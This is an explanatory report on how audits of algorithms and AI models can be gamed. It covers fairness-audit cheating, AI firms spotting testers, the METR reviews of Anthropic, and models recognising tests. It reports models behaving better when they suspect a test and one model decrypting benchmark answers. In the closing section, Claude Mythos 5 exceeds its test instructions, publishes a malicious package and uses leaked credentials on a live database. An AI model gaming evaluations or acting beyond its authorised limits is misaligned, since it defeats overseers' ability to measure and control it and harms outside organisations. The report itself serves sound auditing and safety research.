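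The company can still cheat, but it now has to do so across the whole list. Suppose the list contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the true gap is again 0.26 and the tolerance is 0.25. Ten changed answers would bring the gap for the whole list down to 0.25. The auditor's random 400 might happen to show a larger gap, though, so a company that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to overcorrect. The paper gives a number of changes that is enough:

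changed answers = (gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group in the list

margin = √(2 × ln(4/δ) ÷ size of the smaller group among the answers read)

Here δ is the risk of failing that the company will accept, so δ is 0.05 for a 95% chance of passing. If the answers the auditor reads cover 200 people from each group, the margin is about 0.209. The company then needs (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 changes, instead of the two that would be enough to pass an ordinary audit.

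More changes give the auditor more chances to notice one. The auditor plants canary queries, questions to which it already knows the true answers, and catches the company if it has changed any of them. If the company changes m of its n answers, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching it is:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Godinot and colleagues illustrate this with five canaries and a q of 0.8. The table also shows the result for 50 canaries and two ways for the company to cheat that take fewer resources.

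| What the company aims for | Changed answers | Caught by 5 canaries | Caught by 50 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to pass an ordinary audit | 2 of 400 | 2% | 18% |
| Even chance of passing the hidden audit | 10 of 2,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 95% chance of passing it, rough estimate | About 80 of 2,000 | 15% | 80% |
| 95% chance of passing it, paper's formula | 220 of 2,000 | 37% | 99% |

With five canaries, detection rises from 2% to 37% if the company changes as many answers as the paper's formula gives. The company may be able to change fewer, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not the smallest that would work. A tighter version in the paper's appendix gives 198. The table's rough estimate of 80 assumes that the gap in the auditor's sample follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the company changed only 80 answers, five canaries would catch it 15% of the time.

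A company willing to risk failing can change even fewer answers. With ten changes it has an even chance of passing and the same 2% risk of being caught as in the ordinary audit. Even without cheating it would pass about 40% of the time, because a sample of 400 can't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.26 from one of 0.25. In this example, the hidden audit mainly removes the company's certainty of passing. The auditor gains more from extra canaries than from a longer list. With a list of 20,000, the formula would require about 2,200 changes, which is still 11% of the answers, so a canary would be no more likely to land on a changed answer.

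### Small groups and substitute models

Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to models trained on real data. They assumed that the company wanted to hide half of its gap and to have an 80% chance of passing the hidden audit. These are four of their seven results, each with 50 canaries:

| Data and groups compared | Smaller group's share of the list | True gap | Caught in ordinary audit | Caught in hidden audit |
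|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending predictions, by race | 34% | 0.164 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 40% | 0.028 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit-card defaults, by marital status | 46% | 0.009 | 8% | 15% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 8% | 0.008 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions roughly doubles the share of answers that the company changes, but this follows largely from the set-up, in which the company removes half of its gap against the ordinary audit and the whole gap against the hidden one. Even with the whole gap removed, the formula can't guarantee the company an 80% chance of passing, because the tolerance is smaller than the margin in all seven cases. The table shows how the formulas behave with realistic numbers, but gives little idea of how a real company would respond.

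The hate-speech result is very weak: the hidden audit's detection rate is 2.8%, compared with 15% for marital status, although the gaps are nearly the same. The main difference is the size of the smaller group. When a group makes up 8% of the list, a few changed answers shift its rate a lot, and a canary is unlikely to hit one of them. This is a serious weakness because the people an audit is meant to protect are often a small minority. Godinot and colleagues recommend using a list with enough members of each group and sampling the groups more evenly.

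The company doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, but it also knows the whole list of applications. It could run all 2,000 through a substitute model that is fairer than the one its customers get, and whichever 400 answers the auditor read would probably pass. The cryptography would work as intended and still not detect the substitution, because it proves only that the company stuck to the answers it gave for the list, not that customers get the same ones.

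Only canaries, questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, can expose a substitute model, and those answers have to come from real use. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could get them from crowd workers or from the company's public interface. Crowd workers can say what the right decision would be, but an honest model also makes mistakes, so a disagreement with them proves little. A decision that a customer received is better evidence, provided the company hasn't updated its model since. An auditor running a hidden audit therefore still needs a second source, though a small one can be more useful because a cautious cheat has to change more answers.

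### A different model after the audit

A company can also answer every question truthfully, pass, and then replace the model. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced a standard for this case called manipulation-proofness. An audit meets it if every model that agrees with the recorded answers has nearly the same parity gap. A much less fair replacement would then have to answer at least one question differently, and the auditor could catch the change by asking the questions again.

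This standard is very hard to meet with modern models. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model is flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions works better than picking them at random. With such a model, the auditor can't infer the decision on one applicant from the decision on another. Even after the auditor has checked a tenth of each group, two models that fit the recorded answers can have gaps between the groups that differ by 1.8, out of a possible 2. In the researchers' experiments, flexible models built from decision trees came close to this worst case on two of three datasets. Simple linear models were much easier to audit on the larger datasets.

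Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated in *Fairness Auditing* how much unfairness a company could add after passing an audit. Suppose a lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants and approves 300 of the men and 250 of the women, a gap of 0.1 in approval rates. It could widen the gap by approving the 200 rejected men and rejecting the 250 approved women, a total of 450 possible changes. An auditor who has recorded 100 decisions can block at most 100 of those changes. The other 350 would raise the gap by 350/500, or 0.7, to 0.8.

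A lender is unlikely to go that far, because it would be turning away good customers and its own figures would reveal what it was doing. The calculation shows only what the audit can't rule out. When Verma and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary learning algorithms, which can't fit every pattern, the simulated company could add less unfairness than the formula allows. More audit questions reduced the amount further, but never to zero.

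The obvious remedy is to audit more than once, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call for continuous audits for this reason. The auditor would need new questions each time, because a company that has kept its old answers can repeat them.

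## AI companies that know who is testing their models

A company that hosts an AI model is in much the same position as the lender in these proofs. The model stays on the company's computers, so the company sees every question, knows which account sent it, and decides which version of the model answers. Outside testers usually have to go through the company to reach the model.

### What gives a tester away

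Most testers use an API, an interface through which a program sends text to a model and gets text back. Automation doesn't look suspicious there, because APIs are built for programs. But every request includes a key that belongs to an account, and the account is usually linked to a payment card and an email address, and often to an employer's name.

Many testers are also easy to identify. A government institute that wants to examine a model before its release can only get it from the company, which then knows who is testing and when. Other testers use benchmarks, standard sets of questions for comparing models. Many benchmarks are public, so a company could check incoming questions against them and send the matches to a better model. Unpublished exam questions can also look odd if a thousand unrelated ones arrive in an hour, each repeated ten times.

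AI companies have ordinary reasons to watch for such patterns, including finding people who seek help with weapons and competitors who copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk. A company's ability to identify testers is therefore not evidence that it treats them differently. Proving that requires showing that testers and customers got different models. In the best-known case, the company itself had disclosed the difference in small print.

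### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard, started in 2023, on which anyone can ask a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a score much like a chess rating. Voters don't know which models they are judging, but a company knows which model it has entered.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download, and advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. The Verge pointed out that, according to Meta's own fine print, the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The Arena's operators said Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, tightened their rules and added the downloadable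 version, which ranked around 32nd. A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants".

Meta didn't need to recognise testers, because it had entered a special model for all of them. It had partly disclosed the difference between this model and the one it released, but someone who chose Maverick for its rank would have downloaded a different, less popular model.

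Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before the release of Llama 4. It also found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard was the one a company sold through its API.

Picking the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Each score contains some error because it depends on which people happened to vote. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high. On the usual rating scale, a 20-point advantage raises a model's expected win rate from 50% to 53%, which is small but can change the order of closely ranked models. If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain from choosing the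 best score is real. New votes on the chosen version would separate the real gain from the inflation, since the error in the original score wouldn't carry over.

Companies can also learn from the votes and questions they receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with freely available weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can use to run the model) had received 29.7% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows how much training on such questions can help a model answer similar ones, but not whether any company trained that way.

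Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the Arena was showing one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rivals' models. They disclose this. They also entered private versions of their own to measure the benefit of private testing.

The Arena's operators told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. They argued that it is not unfair for one company to submit more models than another, since any company may submit more. Singh and colleagues say that the Arena had not stated this policy openly and that only some companies knew of it, which weakens the argument. The operators also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. That is a fair reason to leave those models out of the ranking, but the Arena could still publish how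 many versions a company had tried, which readers need to judge the winner's score. Singh and colleagues proposed a public limit, for example three private versions at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores.

### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

Many providers rent out models whose weights are public, and a customer who pays for a large model can't see which one is running. A provider could save money by running a smaller model, or a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats detecting such a swap as a statistical test. The auditor assumes the provider is honest, collects answers, and checks whether the named model would plausibly have written them. A good test rarely flags an honest provider and rarely misses a dishonest one. The chance of catching a dishonest provider is called the test's power.

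*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to detect when an API provider has substituted a different model. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and asks the API each question only once, so the traffic can look like a customer's. For each question, the auditor also gets many answers from the copy, ranks all the answers by how predictable their wording is to the copy, and notes where the API's answer falls. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many questions the ranks spread out evenly. If they bunch together, the API differs from the copy in some way. The method detected substitutes more often than two other tests given the same number of requests, including when the provider replaced only some of the answers.

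An honest provider can fail such a test because providers choose settings that affect the text, such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by examining individual answers. Changing the temperature makes the whole batch of answers more or less likely under the genuine model, whereas a substitute model produces particular answers that are unusual at any temperature. On 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, the test caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Earlier tests, once loosened enough to accept the same honest settings, had no power to detect that level of substitution from 200 requests.

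Suppose an auditor checks 100 providers, five of which secretly replace a tenth of their answers. If the test wrongly flags 6.9% of honest providers and catches 69% of dishonest ones, it would flag about seven honest providers and three or four dishonest ones, so most of the accusations would be wrong. Repeating the test would clear honest providers that failed by chance, but not those whose unusual settings keep causing false alarms.

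In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 commercial services with Meta's published Llama weights and found that 11 produced measurably different text. Compression, faulty software or undisclosed changes could explain the differences, and the result isn't evidence that any provider was singling out auditors.

A provider that singles out suspected auditors will pass all of these tests, because it can give them the genuine model. The tests also need a genuine copy of the model for comparison. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run their main commercial models, so an outsider can only compare one way of accessing the model with another, or this month's answers with last month's. Either comparison might reveal a difference, but not which version the company promised. Some APIs return the probability the model assigned to each word, which gives an auditor more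 to compare than the text alone.

### The API and the product people use

An auditor who tests a model through its API may learn little about the app built on the same model. The app adds the company's instructions, and it may search the web, use earlier conversations and filter dangerous requests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT automatically chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer, while programmers using the API picked a model by name. An auditor who tested only the slower model would have misjudged what many ChatGPT users were getting.

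AI companies openly give some declared testers a different configuration from the one customers get. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organisations. Testing without the safeguards is a sensible way to learn what the model could do for someone who got around them, but the results don't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

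Auditors can study the app itself by using ordinary accounts or asking volunteers to donate their conversations, though many of those conversations will be private. Vetted researchers may eventually get similar records through ChatGPT's designation under the DSA.

### Suspended accounts and a legal safe harbour

A tester who asks a model for bomb instructions, to see whether it refuses, looks just like someone who wants the instructions. Companies' usage rules generally forbid such requests, and a company can take legal action against anyone who makes them or close their account. In a 2025 brief, Stanford HAI, an AI institute, reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that companies often obstruct safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws.

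The brief builds on a Knight First Amendment Institute proposal similar to the safe harbour the institute suggested to Facebook in 2018. Companies would promise not to penalise good-faith research, even if it led to criticism. Researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. The legal part of the promise would rule out lawsuits, and the technical part would protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

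The technical part poses a problem for covert testing. If a university vouches for researchers in advance, the company learns which accounts are theirs, just as X would if it kept a list of researchers' network addresses. Letting researchers appeal after a suspension would avoid this. A researcher could work from an ordinary account, register the study privately with a university, and reveal it only if the company closed the account. The closure would interrupt the study, but the answers already collected would have come from an undeclared account.

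American law partly protects AI testers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered whether they needed an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks, and the Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of protecting them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the outcome a partial win that left gaps, and the next chance to ask for an exemption was three years away. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress protect independent AI safety research directly, which would be more secure than a company's promise because the company can withdraw its promise.

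In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that connects companies with people who look for security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared set of authorisations and legal protections that organisations can adopt. MSSP Alert links it to researchers' fear that platforms will ban them for looking for flaws. The safe harbour protects researchers only if the company that owns the system has adopted it.

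By late 2026, leading AI companies had made their most prominent commitments to evaluators they choose themselves. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. It had also begun to give a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Neither the accord nor the METR arrangement helps a doctoral student whose account Anthropic has closed.

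### What METR learned from Anthropic's private report

METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it had that access. Anthropic's August 2026 report argued, among other things, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to cut passages from the review or block its publication, but it made no cuts, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

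Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reassurance is therefore temporary, since the next model will probably be more capable.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was accurate. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what the monitoring misses could help someone evade it.

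Even with the examples, Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the reasons among its limitations. Anthropic might be underestimating the models' hidden abilities and how often they recognise tests.

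A reviewer who sees only a company's report can find weak arguments in it but is unlikely to find something the company overlooked. Having to hand over raw records exposed one such oversight at Anthropic that summer. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

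METR had caught a smaller error in an earlier report. Anthropic argued in February that its models could not yet automate research and development, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a no, and judged that the survey provided little evidence in any case. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, which was publicly available by then.

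### METR inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

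Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is believable, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. But readers have to take METR's word for how well the hidden evidence supports the estimate.

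METR's access revealed one difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but omitted how close it was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

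The terms Anthropic announced in October look stricter for the company. Six METR researchers get company laptops, desks and internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't block publication and can demand cuts only in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. For the study of research speed, by contrast, Anthropic could cut any non-public information. METR's next assessments will show whether the narrower categories let it publish more of its evidence.

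*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't tell its examiner to leave. Midway through the study of research speed, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work, and METR could not insist on it.

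The charge that METR isn't independent is only partly fair. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it did accept free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague check that person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised cuts. METR has published several conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which suggests this pressure hasn't silenced it. But outsiders can't tell whether the pressure has led METR to soften anything.

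### Covert tests, resident evaluators and the Illinois audits

A covert tester and a resident evaluator can each see things the other can't. A covert tester with an ordinary account gets the answers customers get, provided the company doesn't recognise the account, but can't see why the model gave them or test models the company hasn't released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, examined whether AI agents used inside four companies could slip out of control, a question covert testing couldn't have answered. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the study.

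A resident evaluator can read internal records, but the company knows the evaluator is there and chooses much of what it provides. The evaluator may also spend little time on what customers receive.

Covert testers and a resident evaluator could work together. The covert testers could send a few hundred questions from ordinary accounts while a declared tester sends the same ones under its own name. The resident evaluator could then look up both sets in the company's logs and check which model, instructions and filters were used for each. If the logs showed different treatment, the evaluator could look for the rule that caused it. A company could falsify the logs, but more of its staff would have to know than if it only adjusted some answers. The covert testers would have to keep their account names secret until they had finished and ask questions that resembled those of customers.

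An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any American state. Developers won't be able to cancel these audits the way Anthropic could end METR's access. That answers part of Gyges's objection, but requiring an audit doesn't ensure that it is thorough. Auditors under the DSA have mostly checked procedures. An AI developer could pass such an audit with monitoring as weak as METR suspected at Anthropic, provided it had followed its written plan.

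Yearly audits also leave long gaps. Anthropic's February report covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and by August its risk report was mainly about Mythos 5 and an unnamed model. An auditor who examined the company only in February would not have covered either model.

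## AI models that recognise a test

Even if an AI company treats a tester exactly like a customer, its model may recognise the test from the conversation. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It can mislead an auditor without anyone at the company intending it, because the model may behave better or worse when a conversation looks like a test than it does in ordinary use.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. Researchers measure the ability to recognise tests by asking models to sort tests from real conversations. They measure how often models mention being tested by reading what the models write while they work. Neither method shows whether the model behaves differently as a result. Researchers can check that by running the same model with and without the suspicion that it is being tested, or by comparing its behaviour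 in tests with its behaviour in real use.

### Sorting tests from real conversations

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports an early measurement of how well models recognise a test. Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the study's human baseline. On transcripts of agents, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, the best score was 0.95.

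*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method and applied it to 12 models, using 746 transcripts. After each transcript, the model answers up to five questions, such as whether the user already seems to know what a good answer would look like. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.89. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 0.87 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 0.83. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.76. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the transcripts differ, but each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

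The scores also depend on choices unrelated to the model under study. In a side experiment by Li and colleagues, every model tested rated conversations with Claude as more real than conversations with GPT or Gemini. A benchmark that took most of its real conversations from Claude would therefore make all models look better at spotting tests. The wording of the questions matters too. When asked about the purpose of transcripts from two benchmarks built from realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that it was practical, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually said a test. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can contain a real programming problem.

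Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This reasoning assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

### What models write and what their internals show

Models sometimes mention, without prompting, that they suspect a test. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus wrote that a stray sentence in a document might have been put there "to test if I was paying attention". *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a year later Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

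Researchers usually turn such remarks into a rate by having another model score the transcripts. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7 and counts 4 or more as awareness. A model gets only a 2 for writing that something "seems off", but counts as aware if it writes that someone is testing how it responds. A stricter or looser scoring guide would give a different rate for the same transcripts.

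Counting a model's written remarks about being tested also gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test. In a study by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of some runs. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned it in under 1%, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware. The rate of such remarks can also rise because a model's style has changed. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the system card (the technical report a company publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, states that the model made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them.

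Researchers can look for unspoken awareness in the numbers a model computes as it works. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on these numbers for each of six models. At each model's best layer, the classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. So all six models carry information that distinguishes the two, but the classifier may be detecting a difference in writing style that the model never connects with testing.

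Anthropic uses a more elaborate version for its system cards. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript from an automated behaviour test, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means signs of awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The trade site Forkast reports a rate that Apollo Research measured for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

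| Model | Rate | What the rate counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% early in training, 80% late | Written remarks about being tested | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 29% | Internal signs that the model considers it may be in a test | *Evaluation Awareness* |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Internal signs connected to a concrete choice | cheema |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | Samples showing awareness at high reasoning effort | Forkast |

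Readers can't use the table to rank the models, because each team used its own scenarios and its own definition of what counts as recognising a test. The rise from 32% to 43% among Anthropic's recent models is better evidence of a trend. But cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

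The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line at the top saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1 the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, an auditor who announced the test would have concluded that Fable 5.2 rarely cheats.

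By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, found that tests made models look less safe than they were. It studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models it examined handled these less well in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

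The two results may agree. The line that peralice added also revealed the purpose by stating that the benchmark measured behaviour. A model has a reason not to cheat if it thinks someone is grading its honesty, but it may have a reason to take the shortcut if it thinks someone is grading its programming.

Recognising a test can also inflate a model's score for ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure facts on the web. In some runs the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, so those runs didn't measure how well it searches.

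OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a note that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and told readers to weigh such results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

It is hard to say how much to adjust a model's measured rate of misbehaviour. The formula for a platform that recognises some test accounts works here too. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, recognises 43% of the runs as tests, and never misbehaves in those. Its rate in the runs it doesn't recognise is then 2 ÷ 0.57, or 3.5%. But if it recognises 90% of the runs and mentions this in fewer than half of those, the rate is 20%. If recognising a test makes it behave worse, its rate in unrecognised runs is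 below 2%.

### Cues, and tests that give fewer of them

Some cues are as obvious as the word "HeadlessChrome" in a browser's headers. Mythos Preview mostly remarked on tests when the scenario was extreme, such as one in which a rogue AI had stolen it, or when the prompt said that someone was assessing it. Other cues are in the way people write. Li and colleagues searched for the questions that best brought out each model's ability to recognise a test. For four of six models, these included whether the conversation felt spontaneous, with informal phrasing and reactive follow-ups, and for five, they included who stood to benefit from the conversation. Test designers often have a language model play the user, and its messages can read like a language model's.

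One response is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts with recent conversations, stripped of identifying details, and has the new model continue them. The users' messages are real, but the transcript still contains the older model's replies. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation and could still see an effect of which model had originally taken part. Outside evaluators also can't easily use this method because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally don't have access to users' conversations for privacy reasons.

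A tester without production data can try to imitate it. Ivanov designed a set of tests called LURE for this purpose and reports that they are indistinguishable from the real data. This result holds only for the models and detection methods used to check it, and a newer model may notice something the older ones missed.

A company can also directly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This comes closest to answering the question, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap. But real users set different tasks from testers, so researchers have to decide which situations are comparable, and a poor match could create a false gap or hide a real one. The company also can't make the comparison until people are using the model.

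Before a model's release, researchers can try to alter its sense that it is being tested. They find a pattern in its internal numbers associated with fake content, weaken it, and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that weakening such patterns greatly reduced the model's remarks about testing and increased its misbehaviour. This suggests that the unaltered model looked better in tests than it would have if it hadn't suspected anything. But a pattern for "fake or suspicious content" probably also helps the model notice scams, so weakening it may make the model less careful in general. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because it requires access to the model's weights.

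### Real systems that Claude took for a simulation

So far the worry has been that a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Some models made the opposite mistake in the break-ins Anthropic found during its cybersecurity tests, treating real systems as part of a test.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret text. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

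Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it saw them mainly as operational failures because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

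In one experiment, Anthropic showed each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the session, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly called only three of them real (about 1%). It attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address the rest.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the original model, because the copies were answering a direct question and hadn't read a prompt saying there was no internet. A model that trusts its prompt has some reason to discount a genuine-looking web page, since a thorough simulation would include one. But the original model also had plenty of reasons to check, and after reaching the internet it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

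Anthropic then reran moments from the session with edited evidence. When the edits included signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route to upload the package, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated route instead.

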